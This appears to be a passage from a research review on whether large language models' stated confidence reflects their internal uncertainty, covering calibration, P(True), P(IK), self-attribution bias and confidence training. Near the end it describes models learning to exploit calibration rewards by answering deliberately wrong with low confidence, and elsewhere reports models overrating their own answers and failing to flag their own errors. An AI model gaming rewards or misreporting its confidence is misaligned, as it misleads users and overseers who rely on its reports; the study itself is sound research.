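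*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The instruction-trained versions had an average ECE of 0.29, compared with 0.19 for their base versions, which had only pretraining. This is consistent with the 2023 finding, which compared two signals within one assistant rather than an assistant with its base model. The prompts may also explain part of the gap. Base models saw two worked examples with middling confidence scores, such as 5 and 6 out of 10, and Zhang and colleagues found that example scores influence the scores a model gives.

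A model's tendency to guess is separate from its stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered nearly every SimpleQA question while GPT-5-mini often abstained, but these results don't measure the confidence either model would have stated if asked. A model that guesses at every question could still honestly state 20% confidence in its weakest guesses, and one that often abstains could claim 95% confidence in every answer it does give.

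### Round numbers and the top of the scale

The confidence levels that models state look like the ones people use. Xiong and colleagues found that most fell between 80% and 100% and were multiples of five, and suggested that the models might be imitating human expressions of confidence. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, found a similar pattern in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, where percentages cluster at multiples of five and ten, with especially large spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%.

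Round numbers are weak evidence of imitation, because people round when they sincerely report how sure they are, and a model could round an internal signal the same way.

Clustering at the top of the scale is a bigger problem, because identical scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. When GPT-4 reasoned through GSM8K, it got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence on all of them. Its ECE was only 0.064, even though its stated confidence was no help in finding the mistakes.

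This compression also increased between two generations of one model family. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of stated scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from 1.23 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to 0.71 in its Qwen3 counterpart. Across matched models from the two generations, the average correlation between stated confidence and answer probability fell from 0.34 to 0.22. The study is correlational, so it doesn't show that the narrower spread caused the weaker correlation.

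### Certainty phrases in prompts

Zhou and colleagues reversed the usual experiment by writing the expression of confidence themselves and measuring its effect on the model's answer. They added 50 phrases to short factual questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's...", and had the model continue. If a model had learned that people who sound certain are usually right, it should have answered more accurately after "I'm certain it's".

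GPT-3 was instead less accurate after phrases that strengthen a claim than after phrases that weaken it, averaging 40% and 47% across four question sets. On trivia, it got 42% right after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Phrases that presuppose the claim is true lowered accuracy the most. "We realize it's" reduced accuracy on capital cities to 14%, although many other phrases produced perfect scores on the same questions. The effect was smaller in GPT-4, which got 82% of trivia questions right after hedges and 79% after expressions of certainty.

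Numbers had a similar effect. GPT-3 answered 57% of trivia questions correctly after the phrase "I'm 90% sure it's". Replacing 90% with 100% lowered the probability of the correct answer in 21 of 28 comparisons.

Text in the Pile may explain this. In its text from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, phrases such as "I'm sure" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. Hedges such as "maybe it's" appeared 222 times per million words in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help write, for example, "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people who know the answer hedge out of politeness. Of 100 uses of "100%" that the researchers read, only three expressed complete certainty, and 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure".

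These results support imitation, but they concern how a model responds to a phrase it didn't generate, which may differ from how it generates one. They also include some evidence against imitation, since GPT-3 spread its probability more evenly over the alternatives to its top answer after hedges, as one would expect if the phrases carried some of their ordinary meaning.

### Assigned speakers and difficult questions

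If stated confidence imitates the speaker a prompt implies, changing that speaker should change the stated confidence even when the answers stay the same. Xu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They showed each model ten science questions at a time and asked how many it could answer correctly. The model answered the questions in response to a separate prompt.

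In one experiment, the prompt assigned the model a race, gender and age group. In every role, Llama 3 and Claude 3 predicted lower scores than they achieved. Their estimates were lower in female roles than in male ones, and lower for ages 18–24 and over 55 than for the ages in between. Accuracy hardly changed across roles. The paper is inconsistent about race, as its introduction describes Asian personas as more confident but its results describe Llama 3 as less confident in that role. GPT-4o's estimates barely varied with any of these attributes.

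A second experiment used prompts about an expert, a layperson and a randomly chosen person. All three models gave higher estimates for experts and lower ones for laypeople, again with little difference in accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the demographic results, because the confidence prompt described somebody called "A" and asked how many questions A could answer, whereas the demographic prompts addressed the model as "you". Predicting that a layperson will do worse than an expert at chemistry is reasonable, but it isn't a report about the model.

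Even so, these results show only that an assigned role can change the confidence some models state. A model without an assigned role might still draw on its own uncertainty.

The same study compared the models with people in psychological research by Moore and Healy (2008), who overestimated their scores on hard quizzes and underestimated them on easy ones, so their estimates varied less than their scores. The models' estimates were even less sensitive to difficulty. Llama 3 and Claude 3 stated much the same confidence regardless of their accuracy, while GPT-4o's confidence varied more with its accuracy. The comparison is approximate because the original quizzes were not available and the models answered different questions.

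Neither explanation fits this insensitivity well. On hard questions, a model that copied how people talk should lower its confidence about as much as people do, and one that accurately reported its own chances of being right should lower it more. Nearly constant confidence looks more like a stock reply.

Asking for confidence without an answer improved the estimates on hard questions. On expert-level chemistry, Llama 3's ECE was 0.51 when it gave its confidence with an answer, and 0.22 when it estimated its score on ten questions without answering them. On college biology, which was easy for it, the change made it underconfident and raised its ECE from 0.01 to 0.17. The improvement on hard questions doesn't require self-knowledge, since the prompt contained only the questions and an outsider could also have judged their difficulty. A single estimate for ten questions also can't show whether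 the model can predict which of them it will miss.

### Comparisons with internal signals

More direct tests compare a model's stated confidence with other signals from the model. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on their 30 models, using eight multiple-choice tasks that included grammar, paraphrase and general knowledge. Each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers then recorded the probability the model had assigned to that option relative to the others.

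The two measures had a correlation of 0.48 when results were averaged for each combination of task, model and prompt. For individual questions, which matter to a user deciding whether to trust an answer, the average correlation was only 0.135, so one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. This question-level correlation averaged 0.17 in instruction-trained models and 0.12 in base models, a difference that was not statistically significant.

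For questions with free-form answers, the researchers sampled five responses, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated semantic entropy, which is higher when the responses spread over more meanings. On TriviaQA, ten instruction-trained models tended to state higher confidence where their responses agreed, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.59. On CoQA, where the questions refer to a passage and earlier turns of a conversation, most of the same models had correlations close to zero.

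The researchers added irrelevant praise, criticism or nonsense (such as a sentence about discussing philosophy with a toaster) before the task. In the three models tested, every addition slightly raised stated confidence and reduced its correlation with answer probability. Praise had the largest effect, raising average confidence from 8.4 to 8.8 and lowering the correlation from 0.27 to 0.13.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied confidence expressed in phrases instead of numbers. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently, so they defined what each model's phrases meant based on that model's own behavior. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. The prompt asked for short answers with at most one expression of uncertainty per sentence.

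For each sentence, the researchers sampled more responses to the same question and had another model check whether they contradicted the sentence. They used the share that didn't as the model's internal confidence in that sentence. For each model and dataset, they then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a particular hedge, such as "I think". Sentences without a hedge formed their own category.

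Within a dataset, these averages were fairly stable. A phrase's average in one half of the data predicted the internal confidence for new sentences containing it with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16. On a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so the same phrase could signal quite different levels of confidence on different subjects.

The phrases also differed little from one another. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their averages was between 8% and 29% of the mean, with Gemini 3.1 Pro among the lowest. For most models, the phrases kept roughly the same order across datasets, with rank correlations of about 0.7 or higher, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Without unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini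 2.5 Flash, but stayed at about 0.78 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, whether the model hedges is a better indicator of how stable its answer is than which phrase it uses.

Prompting models to report their internal confidence did not help in either study. Zhang and colleagues instructed models to match their stated confidence to the probabilities from their final layer, but this had no significant effect. Liu and Cohan told four models in a prompt that they had privileged access to their own uncertainty, and the phrases became even harder to distinguish by internal confidence.

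### What a correlation can show

A model's stated confidence can correlate highly with an internal signal even if the model has no access to that signal. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy-looking and hard-looking questions. Its sampling consistency is 100% on half of the easy-looking questions and 80% on the rest, and 60% on half of the hard-looking questions and 40% on the rest. The model states 95% confidence on every easy-looking question and 75% on every hard-looking one, regardless of its consistency.

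A model could base its stated confidence only on how hard each question looks, and that confidence could still have a correlation of 0.89 with its sampling consistency. This is far above the average correlation of 0.135 that Zhang and colleagues found between stated confidence and answer probability. But anyone who read the questions could have produced the same confidence figures, and among questions that look equally hard, the figures would not help identify which answers were stable.

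Difficulty seems to explain some of the observed agreement. In eight of the 13 models that Liu and Cohan tested, the model's internal confidence when it used a given phrase correlated at 0.6 or higher with its accuracy across datasets. The same hedge therefore tended to accompany more stable answers on datasets where the model did well.

Other cues can have the same effect. One task in the 30-model study asked which misspelling of a film or band name was a joke, such as "the polling stones". Accuracy was relatively low, but stated confidence matched answer probability unusually well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stated confidence may have followed how familiar the spelling looked, which an outside reader could also judge, rather than the model's own confidence in its wrong answers.

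A mismatch is more informative, because stated confidence that is unrelated to a signal cannot be a faithful report of it. But a mismatch rules out only a report of the signal that the researchers measured. In larger instruction-trained models, answer probabilities are often close to 1 on almost every question, which leaves little variation for stated confidence to follow. A model might also keep giving the same answer but assign it a lower probability of being correct when evaluating it separately. If its stated confidence followed that probability, it would disagree with the model's sampling consistency but still reflect an internal signal.

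## Asking a model whether its own answer is true

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by showing it an answer and asking whether the answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues tested this on models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and the researchers wanted to know whether the models would also be well calibrated when judging answers they had written themselves.

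### How P(True) works

To obtain P(True), the researchers ask the model a question and sample an answer. They then write a second prompt that repeats the question, labels the answer "Proposed Answer", offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends with "The proposed answer is:". P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". The researchers read this probability directly, so the model doesn't have to write a verdict.

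The second prompt doesn't identify who wrote the proposed answer, and Kadavath and colleagues note that models typically have no explicit way to distinguish tokens they wrote from tokens someone else supplied. P(True) is second-order confidence because it comes from a separate evaluation, but the model may be checking the answer just as it would check someone else's.

The researchers first tried the format on answers that the models had not written. They took multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and showed the model either the correct option or a random wrong one. The 52B model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

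The models' own answers were harder for them to judge, perhaps because a model tends to produce answers it also rates as plausible, even when they are wrong. Without worked examples, P(True) was mostly close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Worked examples improved calibration more than discrimination, so they seem to have helped the models use the scale more than spot errors.

### Larger models and extra samples

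The tests covered trivia, arithmetic, GSM8K word problems, short Python programs, and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the missing last word of a passage. In almost all cases, larger models were better at evaluating their own answers. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right more often than answers in general, and this gap widened as models grew. The larger models also gave better answers, so Kadavath and colleagues concluded that models' ability to check answers had improved faster than their ability to produce them.

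Calibration generally improved with size too, but the small models' scores can be misleading. These models got almost every programming and word problem wrong, so they could be well calibrated just by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

Models of each size also judged answers from the other models. Larger models were better judges, and smaller models' answers were easier for every model to judge. A large model could therefore judge a small model's answers better than the small model could. The small model may still have had privileged access, but not enough to make up for knowing less than the large model.

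In another version, the prompt included five answers sampled from the model. For example, it might list Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each as possible answers for the third US president, then ask whether "James Monroe" was correct. This improved self-evaluation considerably on tasks with short answers, but less on programs and word problems. The list shows, from a small sample, how consistently the model answers. Another model could use it just as well, so the improvement is not evidence of privileged access.

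Agreement among a model's answers to the same question can also be misleading. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared several confidence signals on 99 trivia questions and sampled three extra answers to each. DeepSeek Flash got nine questions wrong, and on four of them all three extra answers repeated the mistake. The same happened on two of the eight questions Claude Sonnet 5 got wrong.

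### Training a model to estimate what it knows

Before a model proposes an answer to a question, P(IK) estimates whether it will answer correctly. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and graded them. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They added an output to the network that produces a single probability at the last token of the question, and fine-tuned the whole model. The training loss for that example is lowest when the output is 20/30, or about 67%, so the target is the model's own success rate.

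A success rate does not always measure knowledge. The researcher Owain Evans gave the example of asking for a composite number (one with divisors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. A model could be right about 75% of the time by naming numbers in that range at random.

The table gives AUROCs for the 52B model. In the first column the model was trained on trivia alone, and in the second on the first four tasks. Neither version was trained on GSM8K.

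| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

P(IK) was also very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but it generalized only partly to other tasks. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained version gave low estimates for nearly every question, so it was badly calibrated and only slightly better than chance at identifying the questions the model could answer. Training on more tasks made it better at identifying which GSM8K questions the model could answer, but changed it from underconfident to overconfident on them. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained P(IK) on science questions with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and also found that it generalized partly to other tasks.

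The high score on arithmetic is less impressive because the problems ranged from adding single digits to calculations such as 622 × 363 − 596, and anyone could tell which were harder. Kadavath and colleagues also compared two pretrained models and found only weak evidence that P(IK) measured anything specific to each model.

### Source material and hints

P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant information, although it was trained on questions without supporting material. When the researchers asked "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the 52B model's estimate was 18%. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. Relevant articles also raised the average estimate across TriviaQA questions, and shorter articles had a larger effect, presumably because the answer was easier to find.

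The researchers then added hints to GSM8K problems. Revealing more of a correct solution generally raised P(IK). Incorrect hints, taken from the model's own failed attempts, produced a lower P(IK) than correct ones but still partly misled the model. Hints written for other problems lowered P(IK). P(IK) therefore depended on more than the presence of extra text.

These results show that P(IK) can reflect what the model can answer from the information it has at that moment, as well as from facts stored in training. They don't show privileged access, because an outsider who read the rodeo article, which names the state, would also become more confident that the model could answer.

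### What these measures leave open

P(True) is the probability of a token, and P(IK) comes from an output that the researchers added and trained, so the model states neither. A model could have an informative P(True) and still write "95%" after every answer. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training models to write a percentage when asked how confidently they could answer a question, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and used the added output instead.

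Another limit is that the models had no post-training. Kadavath and colleagues expected preference-trained models to be less calibrated, and a brief test of one on multiple-choice questions supported this. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the model's probabilities, fixed most of the miscalibration on three sets of questions. With two options, this adjustment turns a probability of 99% into about 86%. Preference training had apparently made the probabilities too extreme without removing the information in them.

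The experiments also did not distinguish what is true from what people say is true. A high P(True) could mean that the model predicts most people would accept the answer.

### A model's own answers and other people's

The format of a conversation usually shows who wrote an answer, unlike the original P(True) prompt. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether this affects confidence. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and placed each option either in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had written it, or in the user's part. They then asked for the model's confidence that the option was correct.

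Six open models were more confident in the same option when it appeared as their own answer. On average, P(True) rose by 16 percentage points, stated percentages by 18, and ratings on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high" by 27. GPT-5.2 showed smaller increases of 8, 11 and 22 points. Calibration was also worse. The prompts differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, so the position of the answer may not explain the whole effect.

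The experimenters had supplied every option, including wrong ones the model might never have chosen, so the extra confidence could not come from a memory of working out the answer. The models were responding to who appeared to have written the answer, which anyone reading the conversation could also see.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with the model's own answers in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice, supposedly from another model, and chose again with its first answer either visible or replaced with "xx". The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities of the two options rather than asking the model to state it.

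Showing Gemma its earlier answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 and lowered its switch rate from 33% to 13%, even though the earlier answer added no evidence about the city. The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. Gemma then switched 33% of the time with the answer visible and 31% with it hidden.

Labels can also matter when models rate quality instead of correctness. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose ingredients for a story and rate one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels, the models did not favor their own selections overall, once the researchers accounted for quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. Labeling a selection as the judge's own, instead of another model's,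 raised its average score by about 0.4 points, regardless of which model had made it.

However, *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that on tasks such as reviewing code, telling a model who wrote the work made little difference. Models rated work more favorably when it appeared as their own earlier turn, especially if they had actually written it.

In these confidence experiments, presenting an answer as the model's own made the model overconfident. Privileged access should make a model's judgments of its own answers more accurate, so this result suggests that the model favored its answer rather than knew more about it.

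The same bias may keep models from pointing out their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models failed, on average, to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in outside text. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) inserted a false claim into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. Some tests also repeated the claim in an outside message, such as a user's message or a stored memory. Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected the false arithmetic claims when they appeared only in its own reasoning, but rejected 87% of them when a memory message repeated them.

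Part of that increase may come from seeing the claim twice. The models also often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so a model that doesn't report a mistake may still have detected it.

### P(True) and stated confidence in newer models

Researchers can compare P(True) with stated confidence by showing a model its full response and changing only how it gives its judgment. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), for example, the model is prompted either to give a score from 0 to 100 or to judge whether the answer is true, with P(True) being the probability it assigns to the "True" option.

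P(True) was better calibrated than stated percentages in all six open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, but both measures were worse after instruction training. Average ECE rose from 0.10 in the base models to 0.29 in the chat versions for P(True), and from 0.39 to 0.61 for stated percentages. This supports the expectation that post-training would harm P(True). Tian and colleagues, by contrast, found that preference training improved numerical statements of confidence, although the models in the Sanz-Guerrero study had to rate every option, not just their top answer.

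Meyer and colleagues compared the confidence a model states alongside its answer with the probability it reports when it reviews that answer later. Neither was consistently better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They call the later figure P(True), but it is a number the model wrote, not a token probability. P(True) had a higher AUROC than the original statement for Claude Sonnet 5 (0.96 compared with 0.94) and a lower one for DeepSeek Flash (0.92 compared with 0.96). Each model made so few errors that these differences could easily be due to chance. Rewording the later question also moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold, although the answers had not changed.

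P(True) performed much worse on questions about data tables. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61 across three models. For Google's Gemini, P(True) was close to chance at 0.51, while stated confidence reached 0.81. A model can therefore have useful information about its errors even when P(True) performs poorly.

P(True) can still add information to the answer probability. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared P(True) with the answer's average probability per token, normalized across the available options. On difficult science questions, P(True) raised the AUROC of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.89. The model's evaluation of its finished answer evidently contained information that this version of the answer probability lacked.

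The gain was much smaller on TruthfulQA, from 0.59 to 0.67, and some models did worse. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, fell from 0.56 to 0.36, so its wrong answers tended to get a higher P(True) than its right ones. A model that has learned one of the misconceptions behind these questions may use it both to answer the question and to check the answer.

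## Training models to put their uncertainty into words

A released model's stated confidence is often a poor predictor of which of its answers are right, even when other signals from the same model are informative. Researchers have tried to fix this by grading a model's answers and training it to state confidence that matches the grades. If the training works, it may have taught the model to put into words a signal it already had, or it may have taught the model to recognize the kinds of answer that tend to be right, a skill another model could learn just as well.

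### GPT-3 and arithmetic

To their knowledge, Lin and colleagues were the first to show that a model can put calibrated confidence in its own answers into words. They used the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and wrote CalibratedMath, a set of 21 kinds of arithmetic task. Most kinds have sub-tasks that differ in the number of digits and in number format, such as "1000" or "1,000". GPT-3's accuracy varied widely between sub-tasks.

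The training examples came only from tasks that involve adding or subtracting. The researchers sampled 100 questions from each sub-task, recorded GPT-3's answers, and measured the share it got right. They used that share as the confidence label for every answer in the sub-task. If GPT-3 got 44 of the 100 right, the label was "44%" for all 100, including the 56 wrong answers. This produced about 10,000 examples, but they stopped training after about 2,700. They kept GPT-3's original answers throughout, so only its confidence could change.

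They then tested GPT-3 on two sets of unfamiliar tasks. One contained questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on these tasks and 21% on the training tasks, so to be well calibrated, it had to state higher confidence than it had learned to. The other set contained multiplication, division and related tasks, which were harder than the training tasks.

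The table gives two measures of error, and lower is better for both. Mean squared error compares each confidence with the outcome, counting a right answer as 100% and a wrong one as 0%. Always stating 50% gives an error of 25 on this scale. The calibration error is similar to ECE.

| Source of confidence | Many answers: squared error | Many answers: calibration error | Multiply-divide: squared error | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
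|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after training | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Answer probability, without training | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| The same confidence for every answer | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

Stated confidence was clearly the best of the four on questions with many answers, although it was still too low. On multiplication and division, it had the worst calibration, and its squared error was no better than that of a constant fitted to the training set. The result also depended on the training tasks. When the researchers trained GPT-3 on multiplication and division instead, its stated percentages had a squared error of 36.3 on questions with many answers, close to the 37.4 for the answer probability.

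### The case against imitation

Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 was not imitating people. Its strengths and weaknesses in arithmetic differ from people's, so copying human confidence would not have made it calibrated. In one version of the experiment, GPT-3 expressed its confidence with one of five words instead of a percentage. The names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" worked very slightly better than an ordered scale from "lowest" to "highest". People don't use "sam" to express a level of certainty, so GPT-3 must have learned what each name meant from the training examples.

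GPT-3 also needed few examples. With 50 in the prompt and no change to the network, its calibration was almost as good as after fine-tuning. Fifty examples cover only a tiny part of the range of questions, so Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 already represented features related to confidence and that the examples showed it which ones to use. However, they calculated confidence in this test by averaging GPT-3's five most likely responses, weighted by probability, so the single number it would have written might have been less accurate.

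These findings are good evidence against imitation of human confidence, but they don't show that GPT-3 was reporting its own uncertainty about each answer. Each label was GPT-3's average accuracy on a sub-task. The researchers acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. A model could learn the labels perfectly just by recognizing how hard each kind of question was for GPT-3, and it would then state the same confidence for right and wrong answers within a sub-task.

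Training was stopped early because, as it continued, GPT-3's confidence moved closer to the sub-task averages but its squared error on individual answers stopped improving or got worse. GPT-3 may have begun with some information about individual answers that training on averages then erased, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

The researchers trained a small statistical model on the number of digits, the operation and the number format to test whether these simple signs of difficulty were enough. They also trained a classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network produces to represent a text. The table shows the squared errors.

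| Source of confidence | Many answers | Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, after training | 29.0 | 12.7 |
| Hand-made difficulty features | 29.7 | 17.7 |
| Classifier on embeddings | 31.2 | 14.0 |

GPT-3's scores differ from those in the first table because this comparison uses the version with five names, according to the paper's appendix. That version barely beat the difficulty features on questions with many answers but clearly beat them on multiplication and division. The version with percentages would have shown the opposite pattern, with a large lead on questions with many answers (22.0 to 29.7) and a smaller one on multiplication and division (15.5 to 17.7). The two scores near 29 on questions with many answers are both poor, since always choosing the middle name, which stood for 50%, would have scored 25.

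GPT-3 therefore did better than the difficulty features in every comparison, but those features were a weak baseline. The statistical model's training data contained no multiplication or prime numbers, so it could not learn how hard those operations were. Another language model could probably predict that naming a number smaller than 100 is easy and that multiplying large numbers is hard, without access to GPT-3.

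The embeddings are also ambiguous evidence. Lin and colleagues take the classifier's success as tentative evidence that GPT-3 had learned relevant features before the confidence training. But the embeddings came from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had separately fine-tuned to judge similarity of meaning. The researchers expected the original model to give similar results. Still, the embeddings came from what was in effect a different network, and they contained some information about whether each answer was right, as one would expect if the useful features were public cues.

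### Labels for individual answers

Later methods replaced the sub-task averages with labels for individual questions or answers. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 responses to each question and counted how often each answer appeared. They used graded questions to convert these frequencies into chances of being right. For example, if answers that make up 70% of the samples are right only 55% of the time, the method would label such an answer "medium confidence", the middle of five phrases. They then fine-tuned the model to give an answer followed by its phrase, so that a single response would convey a confidence estimate that had previously required many samples.

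The researchers tested two models on two question sets, and this method had the highest AUROC in all four combinations. Llama 3.2 3B improved the most on questions about social situations, from 0.55 when they simply asked for its confidence to 0.78 after training. Ministral 8B rose only from 0.54 to 0.63 on the same questions. The trained phrases also did better than a method that measured the spread of 20 sampled answers at test time.

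Training also lowered accuracy in all four cases, compared with simply asking for confidence. Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell from 61% to 53%. One reason may be the wrong answers in the training data. Including more of them in a smaller model's training data raised its AUROC from 0.72 to 0.76 but reduced its accuracy from 53% to 45%.

Hager and colleagues describe their method as teaching a model to express uncertainty based on its internal state. The training labels come from that model's own behavior and can differ between two answers to the same question. But models tend to repeat the same answer more often on easy questions, so a model could still learn much of the pattern from cues anyone could see, such as how easy a question looks.

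### Confidence labels that led to self-checking

In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on models that reason before they answer. For each GSM8K word problem, they sampled ten solutions and used the share with the right answer as the confidence label. The training loss covered only the confidence statement, so the training didn't directly teach the model how to reason.

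Llama 3.2 3B nevertheless began to check its work. After training, 20% of its responses included a check, such as recalculating a result, compared with under 1.5% before. Responses with the lowest stated confidence were nearly five times as long as the model's average response before training. On new GSM8K problems, AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81 and accuracy from 69% to 71%. On MATH-500, a harder problem set it had not trained on, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.63 and accuracy from 41% to 57%.

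As a control, the researchers also trained the model with random confidence labels. This lowered its ECE on GSM8K from 0.21 to about 0.11, compared with 0.06 for correct labels, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement didn't require labels that matched the questions. Random labels may have helped just by making an overconfident model give lower numbers. Correct labels did matter for response length, which averaged 227 tokens before training, 289 with correct labels and about 239 with random ones.

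The self-checking suggests that confidence training affected how the model worked on problems as well as the number it wrote at the end. It doesn't establish that the model has privileged access to its own uncertainty, because a reader who saw the model recalculating could also infer that it was unsure.

### A preregistered failure and a later success

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, preregistered a similar experiment before collecting the evaluation data. The model was Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of trivia questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other trivia questions and turned the number of right answers into a confidence label, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

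To avoid teaching Gemma wrong answers, the plan was to train it only on the 1,107 questions for which its most common answer was right. This training reduced AUROC to 0.51 and accuracy from 57% to 50%. Under the registered rules, the project should have stopped there. The filter had removed almost all the low-confidence labels, so Gemma could do well in training by writing "95%" after every answer.

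In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli trained the model on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.77. Another copy, trained with the same labels shuffled among the questions, reached only 0.50, so learning the format or the range of numbers could not explain the improvement. The model trained on unshuffled labels stated 5% on 494 questions, of which it got 22% right, and 95% on 498, of which it got 77% right, so it was not expressing fine degrees of doubt.

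The model's accuracy was still only 50%, about as low as with the filter, so the wrong answers in the new training data probably don't explain the loss. Because training changed the model's answers, some of the gain in AUROC may come from answers that were easier to sort into right and wrong. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62.

The labels depend on an answer key, although Cacioli describes them as a measure of self-consistency. If Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times, it would be perfectly consistent, but its label would be 5%. The labels therefore gave Gemma information about its mistakes that it might not have been able to get from its own uncertainty. Cacioli also warns that the model may have learned surface features of questions it always or never got right, since 85% of the training questions fell into one of those two groups. Shuffling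 the labels can't rule this out, because it also breaks the link between the labels and those features.

### Rewarding truthful confidence

Researchers can also reward a model for how well its confidence fits the outcome, instead of supplying a label. They can do this with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score for stating the true probability. *ConfTuner* (2025) builds such a rule into ordinary fine-tuning and proves that the resulting loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence token closest to its actual chance of being right.

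Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Their method, RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, gives each response the reward

R = a − (c − a)²,

where c is the stated confidence and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

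Subtracting this penalty from p, the average value of a, gives an average reward of

p² − (c − p)².

The second term is zero only when c equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Without the separate point for a right answer, the model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Stating 50% confidence in an answer that had a 50% chance of being right would lose 0.25. Even with that point, this strategy can still score better under some scoring rules. Suppose the reward used the logarithmic score, which adds ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The model would then do better by being deliberately wrong whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

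Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem. RLCR's formula does, but giving its squared penalty any weight above one would bring the problem back. In their experiments, models trained with exploitable rewards learned to exploit them on some questions. They also found that rewards maximized by the same honest confidence reports can still push models toward overconfidence or underconfidence, because they penalize the two kinds of error differently.

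RLCR's reward is closely related to the proposal that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a reward for answering or abstaining at a given level of acceptable risk. Averaging that reward evenly over all risk levels gives the same formula as RLCR. A model that honestly states a single confidence number is in effect choosing whether it would answer under each possible penalty.

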